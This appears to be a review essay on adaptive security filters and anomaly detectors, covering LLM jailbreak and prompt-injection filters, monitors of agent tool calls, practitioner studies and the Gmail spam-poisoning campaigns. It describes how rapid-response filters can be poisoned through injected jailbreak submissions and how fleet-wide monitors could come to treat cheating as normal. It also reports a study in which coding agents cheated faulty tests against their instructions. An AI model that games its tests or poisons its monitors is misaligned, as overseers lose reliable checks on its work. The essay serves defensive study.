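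Filters for a single kind of attack can do much better. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested AdvGuard, a classifier that detects attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, which contains its operator's instructions. When the researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98 per cent of attacks from the omitted family and raised no false alarms. Each test had about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. All four families also have the same aim, which probably makes it easier for a classifier trained on three of them to recognise the fourth. The result fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to choose a specific threat and a narrow task.

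### The actions of agents

An agent's tool calls resemble the system calls that Forrest and colleagues monitored in 1996. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that uses only the order, inputs and outputs of an agent's tool calls. An operator can collect these at the network gateway without seeing the agent's prompts or reasoning.

Reducing a sequence of actions to one point can hide the action that matters. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that standard anomaly detectors, including an isolation forest, had F1 scores below 0.70 when given the average of an agent's steps. If an agent takes 20 steps and one of them sends a customer list to a stranger, that step makes up only a twentieth of the average. Comparing the steps with the assigned task raised F1 to about 0.82, but this method ignored the order of the steps and worked poorly across different record formats.

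*TrajAD* (2026) trains a supervised detector on normal agent runs and on copies altered to contain errors. The detector outperformed general-purpose language models at finding anomalies and the steps where they occurred. Its training covers only errors that its designers knew how to create, so other kinds of error would be a harder test.

### When harmless use looks unusual

To measure how often filters flag unfamiliar but harmless use, Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which was absent from the training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added it flagged 10.9 per cent, and with the Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4 per cent. An operator who added the Mahalanobis distance to catch more unseen failures would therefore have blocked almost all harmless conversations in Swahili.

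Updating the Mahalanobis detector largely solved this problem. After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to its training data, it flagged only 7.6 per cent of such conversations, and its average detection rate on unsafe conversations did not fall.

The small number of examples may also help an attacker. Someone could send 20 harmless conversations in an unusual style, wait until the operator adds them to the training data, and then make a harmful request in the same style. The anomaly detector might well accept it, leaving the guard model as the only defence. Feng and colleagues did not test this.

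A filter calibrated on curated prompts can flag ordinary users' prompts more often than intended. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5 per cent of prompts from a curated collection of instructions. On real users' prompts, MTK then flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 per cent, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the rate back to about 5 per cent, but on Llama-2 it also cut average detection from 96.5 to 57.0 per cent. The experiment compared datasets rather than measuring change over time, but a frozen filter would be affected in much the same way if its users changed.

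Classifiers trained on known attacks can have the same problem. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that standard probes flagged 41 to 80 per cent of conversations that contained no injection. The probes had probably learned incidental features of the training examples, since text length and position in the conversation alone separated most attacks from harmless text in the usual test. Adding harmless versions of the same conversations to the training data cut false alarms to between 4 and 27 per cent. False alarms stayed low in new applications, but detection depended on the model and on how the operator set the threshold.

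*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) similarly warns that a filter may learn to treat a language or script as a sign of attack if developers use translation mainly to disguise harmful prompts in the training data.

### Updating a filter after a new attack

An operator can also update a filter by training it on each new attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) start from a successful jailbreak that someone noticed afterwards. Another language model writes many variants that make different harmful requests. The operator then trains the filter on these variants and on harmless prompts from real users.

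Peng and colleagues tested this on six attack strategies. A single example of each strategy cut its success rate more than 240-fold, and the success rate of modified versions more than 15-fold. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Generating more variants of each example helped far more than using a more capable model to write them. But the method doesn't find new attacks, so it relies on the operator recognising harmful answers soon after the model gives them.

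*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how much updating a filter helps, using ten months of data from 2023 with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. A filter trained on the first month and then frozen caught 95.8 per cent of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Retraining every week raised this to 99.7 per cent. The result was the same whether people labelled the new data or the previous week's filter did.

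The self-labelling filter worked because the attacks changed slowly. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, so the attacks in a new week were often familiar. When Piet and colleagues began with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-labelling filter caught slightly fewer jailbreaks than the frozen one, 97.5 per cent against 98.0 at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The filter also did badly on two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data, catching 10 per cent of one and 14 per cent of the other among prompts that produced harmful answers.

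Piet and colleagues therefore added a separate test of whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other harmful questions. This caught 51 and 79 per cent of the new attacks. They assume throughout that attackers do not know about the filter, so the experiment does not show whether slow poisoning could corrupt its labels.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) use anomaly detection in *AdaptiveGuard* to decide when to update a filter. They first tested Llama Guard, a widely used guard model, which caught 72 per cent of plainly harmful requests but only 12 per cent of the same requests disguised with a simple text encoding. Their filter measures each prompt's Mahalanobis distance from known safe and unsafe prompts, and trains on any prompt that is far from both. It recognised 95.5 per cent of unseen jailbreaks as unusual, and needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection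 rate on a new attack. Harmless prompts in a new language might look just as unusual, so a filter like this needs some way to avoid learning to block them.

Updating can also make a filter worse with no attacker involved. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 1,600 reference prompts with examples resembling one attack family and reset the threshold to give a 5 per cent false positive rate. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2 to 100 per cent, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5 to 72.7 per cent. On Mistral, detection of that family fell from 43.8 to 32.4 per cent, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2 to 9.5 per cent.

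### Poisoned updates

Anthropic has since adopted Rapid Response in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which the company described in 2025. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could poison the kind of updates Rapid Response makes.

The attacker can only submit jailbreaks, and cannot change the harmless training data or the labels. The submissions must still work as jailbreaks, or the operator will not use them. They also carry a prompt injection that leads the model writing the variants to produce training examples that suit the attacker. In an experiment with 6,000 training examples, 18 poisoned submissions were enough to control about 1 per cent of the examples.

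Huang and colleagues used this both to cause false alarms and to hide attacks. After a poisoning attack aimed at professional law, the filter blocked 98 per cent of harmless questions on that subject. Across five targeted subjects, it blocked an average of 77.8 per cent of harmless questions, compared with 4.7 per cent on other subjects. An operator who watched only the overall false positive rate could easily miss this. In the other attack, the filter learned to treat a theme the attacker chose as a sign of safety. It then missed up to 96 per cent of harmful requests that included the theme.

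The experiment used about 900 submitted jailbreaks, so the poisoned ones made up about 2 per cent. Peng and colleagues' method can work from one example of each strategy. If an operator learned from only a handful of submissions, a single poisoned one could make up a much larger share of the new training data. Rapid Response is valuable because it learns so much from so few examples, but this probably also makes it easier to poison.

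Two defences helped. The first, a language model that screened submissions, missed about 10 per cent of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the clean ones. The second worked better: writing the variants with a model trained to resist prompt injection cut the false positive rate on law questions from 98 per cent to zero. But Huang and colleagues used fixed attacks and expect an attacker who adapts to the defence to do better. The filter also still learned to miss attacks when they put poisoned examples directly into its training data, which protecting the model that writes the variants does not prevent.

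Huang and colleagues conclude that a rapid-response system cannot combine fast adaptation, good generalisation and resistance to manipulated data. Their experiments show a serious conflict between these aims in current designs, but don't prove that it is unavoidable. Their filter also learns from labelled attacks. There seems to be no published test of slow poisoning against a detector that learns from live use what normal prompts, activations or agent actions look like, so the best evidence on that question still comes from network data.

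### When a fleet of agents defines normal

An operator with thousands of agents might flag any agent whose behaviour differs from that of the others. The operator then doesn't need to define good behaviour in advance, and the baseline adjusts to legitimate changes in the work. But this method relies on most agents behaving well.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted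 if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. Cheating also spread from one agent to another.

These results suggest that a monitor with a fleet-wide baseline could learn to treat cheating as normal, though Vaid did not test one. A monitor that flags any behaviour shown by fewer than 10 per cent of agents during the past week would flag cheating if 7 per cent of agents had cheated, but accept it if 33 per cent had. If cheating spread to more than 90 per cent of the fleet, the monitor would flag the few agents that still reported the faulty test. This could happen without an attacker, although someone who wanted to poison the monitor might only have to get a few visible cheats accepted.

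Adding more agents might not help, because copies of the same model that read the same record are not independent sources. The operator could instead compare the fleet with a stored set of runs that people had checked for cheating. This comparison would reveal the rise from 7 to 33 per cent, but people would have to check new runs whenever the agents received a new tool or a different kind of task.

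## Deployed systems and what practitioners report

Sommer and Paxson noted in 2010 that few anomaly detectors built on machine learning were in use. Many more organisations use machine learning in security now, but they publish little about how well it works or how often attackers corrupt it. The evidence comes mainly from a few first-hand accounts by large companies and from interviews with the people who handle alarms.

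### Attempts to retrain Gmail's filter

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users, who can report that a message it blocked was not spam. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's work against abuse, Bursztein (2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly exploited this by marking huge numbers of spam e-mails as legitimate. Google saw at least four large campaigns of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018.

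Bursztein does not say how many accounts were involved or how much the classifier changed, so the campaigns show that attackers attempt poisoning on a large scale, but not that it worked. The campaigns were also cruder than slow poisoning. The spammers gave real spam false labels that an honest reviewer could have corrected, whereas a slow poisoner can send messages that really are harmless.

Bursztein recommends three safeguards for filters that learn in this way. The operator should prevent a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying much of the training data, for instance by giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. Before releasing a retrained classifier, the operator should run it beside the old one on the same traffic and compare their classifications. The operator should also require the new classifier to correctly label a trusted, curated reference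 set of attacks and ordinary messages.

Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss a series of small shifts, just as the filters for network coordinates missed slow poisoning. The curated set can reveal gradual damage because it does not change with the stream, but only if it includes the kind of message the attacker wants to get through. The limit on each user is less effective when accounts are cheap. Bursztein notes that restrictions on what a single account or address may do have helped create a busy black market in both, so a spammer with enough money can buy a larger share of the training data.

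Attackers also use feedback to get legitimate content penalised. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in app stores. Bursztein advises operators never to let user feedback trigger a penalty directly.

### Attacks that nobody anticipated

The same account describes one of the clearer cases of anomaly detection catching a new kind of abuse. When the price of Bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, many people tried to mine cryptocurrency on Google's cloud computers without paying, by abusing free trials, using stolen credit cards and hijacking customers' accounts. Google had not foreseen abuse on this scale, but it already had an anomaly detector that tracked each rented machine's use of resources over time. Because that use changes greatly when a machine starts mining, Google could use the detector to curb the abuse and warn customers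 whose machines had been compromised.

This case fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to choose a narrow task. Mining needs a lot of computing power, so a miner who stayed close to normal use to avoid detection would also have earned less. The case is also consistent with the experiments, in which detectors trained only on normal data caught the attacks that stood out in the features they measured. But Bursztein gives no detection rate or false positive rate, and a company is more likely to describe a success like this than an attack its detector missed.

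Defenders can also find an attack without a signature or an anomaly detector. A lead analyst interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) described doing this during the outbreak of WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. Security researchers quickly published descriptions of how the worm spread, and the analyst's team used them to search for traces of it before any signatures were available.

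AI companies have a similar problem with misuse of their models. In *Clio* (2024), Anthropic describes a tool that groups conversations with its model Claude by what users are doing. It uncovered a network of automated accounts that were using the free version to write spam for search engines. No single conversation looked harmful. Miles McCain, a co-author, explains in Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* that asking for blog keywords is fine, and the abuse becomes apparent only when many accounts do it together. Anthropic's staff investigated and banned the accounts.

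Clio serves much the same purpose as an anomaly detector, though it is not one in the strict sense because it does not flag departures from a learned normal that exceed a threshold. Anthropic, which renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, uses it to look for unknown kinds of misuse when it launches new capabilities and before major world events. Bursztein found that attackers are quick to probe new products. A launch also changes what ordinary users do, so the operator has the least experience of normal use when new attacks are most likely.

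Anthropic's later reports on misuse are harder to use as evidence for anomaly detection. *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources as the ways Anthropic finds suspicious activity, but does not break down detections by source. In 2026 Anthropic also began to score the risk posed by people who misuse its models, combining the output of its safety classifiers with threat intelligence indicators. In response to an espionage campaign that it disclosed in November 2025, Anthropic expanded its detection capabilities and developed better classifiers to flag malicious activity. These changes resemble the updates in Rapid Response.

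Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, contains strong evidence of the limits of signatures. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to modify and rebuild it until they no longer did. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Some of its malware also blocked security updates on the victim's machine so that new signatures would not arrive.

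This was evasion rather than poisoning, and it makes a detector that needs no description of the malware more attractive. An attacker can buy a security product and test malware against it, but can't so easily obtain a detector trained on one ministry's traffic. That advantage shrinks once the attacker can watch the traffic and train a close copy of the detector, as Kloft and Laskov pointed out.

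### False alarms and unannounced change

A security operations centre is a team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who work in such centres, then interviewed 21 people from seven centres, five of which were in the UK. The table shows how respondents reacted to some of the survey's statements.

| Statement | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
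|---|---|---|---|
| My tools frequently produce false positives | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| My tools frequently fail to detect attacks | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Most intrusion detectors produce an overwhelming number of alerts | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| People can detect anomalies that automated systems miss | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Keeping up with changes to the network is difficult but necessary | 1 | 4 | 15 |

Respondents were much less certain about missed attacks than about false alarms. One likely reason is that analysts handle false alarms every day but may never hear of an attack that no tool flagged.

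The 99 per cent in the study's title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most false alarms were what another interviewee called benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects the condition it looks for but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an SQL injection alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data.

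Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools, and most of the alarms that interviewees described came from signatures and hand-written rules. Signatures therefore also produce false alarms, which many researchers treat as mainly a problem for anomaly detectors. Some signatures were deliberately broad to catch new malware variants, so they also fired on harmless activity. A more accurate detector would not remove benign triggers, because analysts need knowledge of the organisation to dismiss them.

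Analysts often do not learn about legitimate changes in time. One team saw a surge in a type of traffic that network devices use to test connections, and the networking staff who sat next to them could not explain it. The cause was a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling either group. Another team spent time investigating large transfers from a customer to an unfamiliar company, then discovered that the customer had recently bought that company.

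These cases weaken defences that wait for a known cause before accepting a change. The earlier calculation for such a defence assumed that 95 per cent of legitimate changes have an entry in the maintenance records. If the figure were 60 per cent and attackers could still forge or exploit an entry in 10 per cent of attacks, the two error rates would total 50 per cent instead of 15. That would still be far better than using the stream alone, but analysts would have to investigate four in ten legitimate changes.

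Newer tools have the same difficulty. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 about using language models in operations centres. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night, and it had no information about what was normal in that organisation. About half the participants could imagine language models detecting anomalies in logs, but thought it would be hard to achieve. They wanted alarms to follow fixed, predictable rules, and doubted that a language model could process millions of log entries a day.

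Too many false alarms can also lead analysts to ignore a real one. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A malware detector installed months earlier raised an alarm, and analysts in Bangalore passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical. The case is a real-world example of Axelsson's warning that people stop responding when few alarms are real.

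### How practitioners keep detectors up to date

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners, including analysts, developers and managers, in 2021 and 2022. Fourteen had used or designed tools based on machine learning, usually alongside hand-written rules. This proportion is much higher than in the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, but it does not show that use grew that quickly, because Mink and colleagues recruited people with experience of tools that classify attacks, including some who built them.

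Participants disagreed about whether machine learning catches new attacks. Some valued its ability to generalise, and one said it could sometimes stop even zero-day attacks. Several others saw a practical limit. A manager with 25 years' experience explained that a new attack may require new features and samples and a retrained model. In the experiments with unseen attack families, the same classifier often caught one new family and missed another, which supports both views.

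The same manager estimated that a good signature lasts 30 to 90 days and a machine-learning model 90 days to six months. Models lasted longer in most of the experiments on legitimate change. The best detector on the Kyoto honeypot data still worked well three years after training, and the frozen classifier that Zha and colleagues tested on a company's traffic lost about two points over several months. The manager may have been thinking more of new attacks than of changes in normal traffic, and customers may reject a commercial tool after a smaller decline than a researcher would consider a failure. Drebin's rapid decline on Android malware is closer to the manager's estimate.

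Mink and colleagues' participants also had trouble deciding how much data to use. One developer's team collected 30 days of normal activity for an anomaly detector, more than they had thought necessary, and still suspected that the model could have been better. Thirty days contains only one run of a monthly maintenance job and misses yearly events such as the application season that caused problems for PAYL. Another participant said it had taken a couple of years to build the systems that collect the data.

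Mistakes were easier to correct in rules than in learned models. An engineer can quickly add an exception to a rule, but a learned model must be retrained on many examples of the unusual case. One researcher described using a quick rule against a new threat while developing a longer-lasting solution. An organisation can therefore leave its model frozen for a while and adapt the rules around it. This limits how much an attacker can influence the model's training, but it requires people who understand both the rules and the local network.

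In the later interviews by Thurner and colleagues, many practitioners wanted models tailored to their own organisation but lacked the data or expertise to train them. They said they kept up by switching to the newest commercial models. Suppliers now largely decide when and how these organisations' models are updated. An attacker who controls traffic at one customer has little influence on a model trained elsewhere, but a supplier that trained its model on corrupted data could harm many customers at once.

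Organisations that train their own detectors usually depend on analysts for labels, and analysts have little time. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, respondents whose centres received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in teams of fewer than 20 analysts. Each analyst would have over 5,000 alerts a day to review, so software has to combine and filter most of them first.

Analysts also make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese showed 12 employees of an operations centre real alarms from that centre and asked whether each one indicated a true security problem. The employees were right in 83 per cent of cases, but could hardly ever give a correct justification. If a detector learned from these verdicts, about one label in six would be wrong. Mateen tolerated a higher share of wrong labels, but those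 errors were random, whereas mistakes that come from shared habits may all bias a model in the same direction.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes fourteen months of fieldwork at a university's operations centre, where 10 to 20 student analysts did much of the initial checking of alarms. They relied partly on local knowledge of users, systems and recurring alarm patterns. A participant in Thurner and colleagues' study suggested that a language model could do some of this checking by comparing each new alarm with past ones and recommending the same response. Such a tool would itself be an adaptive detector, and an attacker might be able to poison it by repeatedly triggering an alarm with harmless activity until analysts routinely dismissed it, then launching an attack that triggers the same alarm. None of the participants reported using such a tool, so the risk is hypothetical for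 now.

Practitioners' worries are also already shifting from false alarms to missed attacks. Mink and colleagues' participants said that customers would throw out a tool that raised too many false alarms, but they tolerated missed attacks because other tools might catch them. Most of Thurner and colleagues' participants wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms, fearing that analysts would come to trust the models too much and miss an attack. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A manager described how people who find a model reliable skip one review, then another, until the model is making decisions without anyone having approved this. Running a frozen and an adaptive detector together as a defence depends on this kind of human review.

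### Fear of poisoning and experience of it

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), a team at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. They gave each organisation a list of attacks on machine learning and asked which would harm the organisation most. Poisoning was the most common answer, chosen by ten, followed by model theft, chosen by six. Only two chose adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to evade a model.

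This ranking is weak evidence of how often poisoning happens. Only five of the organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that many may have been thinking of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked futuristic and that the main threats were targeted phishing e-mails and malware. Three of the 25 organisations that answered a question about protection said they secured their machine-learning systems. The study left out distribution shift, so it does not show how organisations weighed the risk of poisoning against the need to update.

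According to *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Bieringer and colleagues found evidence of rudimentary attacks on AI systems in 15 interviews with practitioners. Mink and colleagues' participants knew that poisoning threatens learned models more than hand-written rules, but only four of the 18 considered resistance to attack important when choosing a tool. More of them cared about accuracy in ordinary use.

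By 2025 and 2026, more people were thinking about poisoning. Thurner and colleagues deliberately left it off the list of risks they presented, but participants kept raising it, along with prompt injection. They often cited demonstrations they had heard about, and the study describes no case of a participant's detector being poisoned. Participants were less concerned about models becoming outdated. Almost all of them linked this risk to new kinds of attack, although one security chief said attacks had stayed largely the same for five to ten years, and overall they considered it manageable. Their view contrasts with the experiments, where some frozen detectors eventually did worse than guessing, but they were discussing language models that a supplier regularly replaces, not a detector trained once on local traffic.

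### Why successful slow poisoning is hard to observe

The known Gmail campaigns were large enough for Google to notice. Attackers who poison a detector slowly are trying to avoid notice, and if they succeed, the detector raises no alarms to count. The victim may learn of the theft from a ransom demand or from customers whose data have appeared for sale. Even then, investigators may find out that the detector missed an attack but not why.

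Suppose the office in the upload example keeps its logs for 90 days and discovers the theft the morning after. The logs would show nightly uploads growing from about 127 to 186 gigabytes, an increase of less than 50% that could easily be mistaken for the effect of a busy quarter. They would no longer cover the first nine months of poisoning. To recognise the poisoning, investigators would need older logs or saved versions of the detector, and a reason to compare them.

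A company that recognises successful poisoning has good reasons to keep quiet. Publishing the details would embarrass it and could help other attackers. Researchers can partly overcome this reluctance by promising interviewees anonymity, but interviews have their own biases. Alahmadi and colleagues reached their interviewees through senior managers, and Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have exaggerated how carefully they check a model's output. The samples are also small, and most participants in both studies worked in Europe.

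The shortage of confirmed cases therefore has at least two plausible explanations. Slow poisoning may be common but undetected, or it may be rare because attackers have easier options, such as a phishing e-mail or malware that AI agents rebuild until no security product detects it. An intruder who can get in this week has little reason to spend a year gradually enlarging a nightly upload. If poisoning is rare mainly because other attacks are easier, better defences against evasion could make it more attractive, and the lack of past cases would be a poor guide to future risk.
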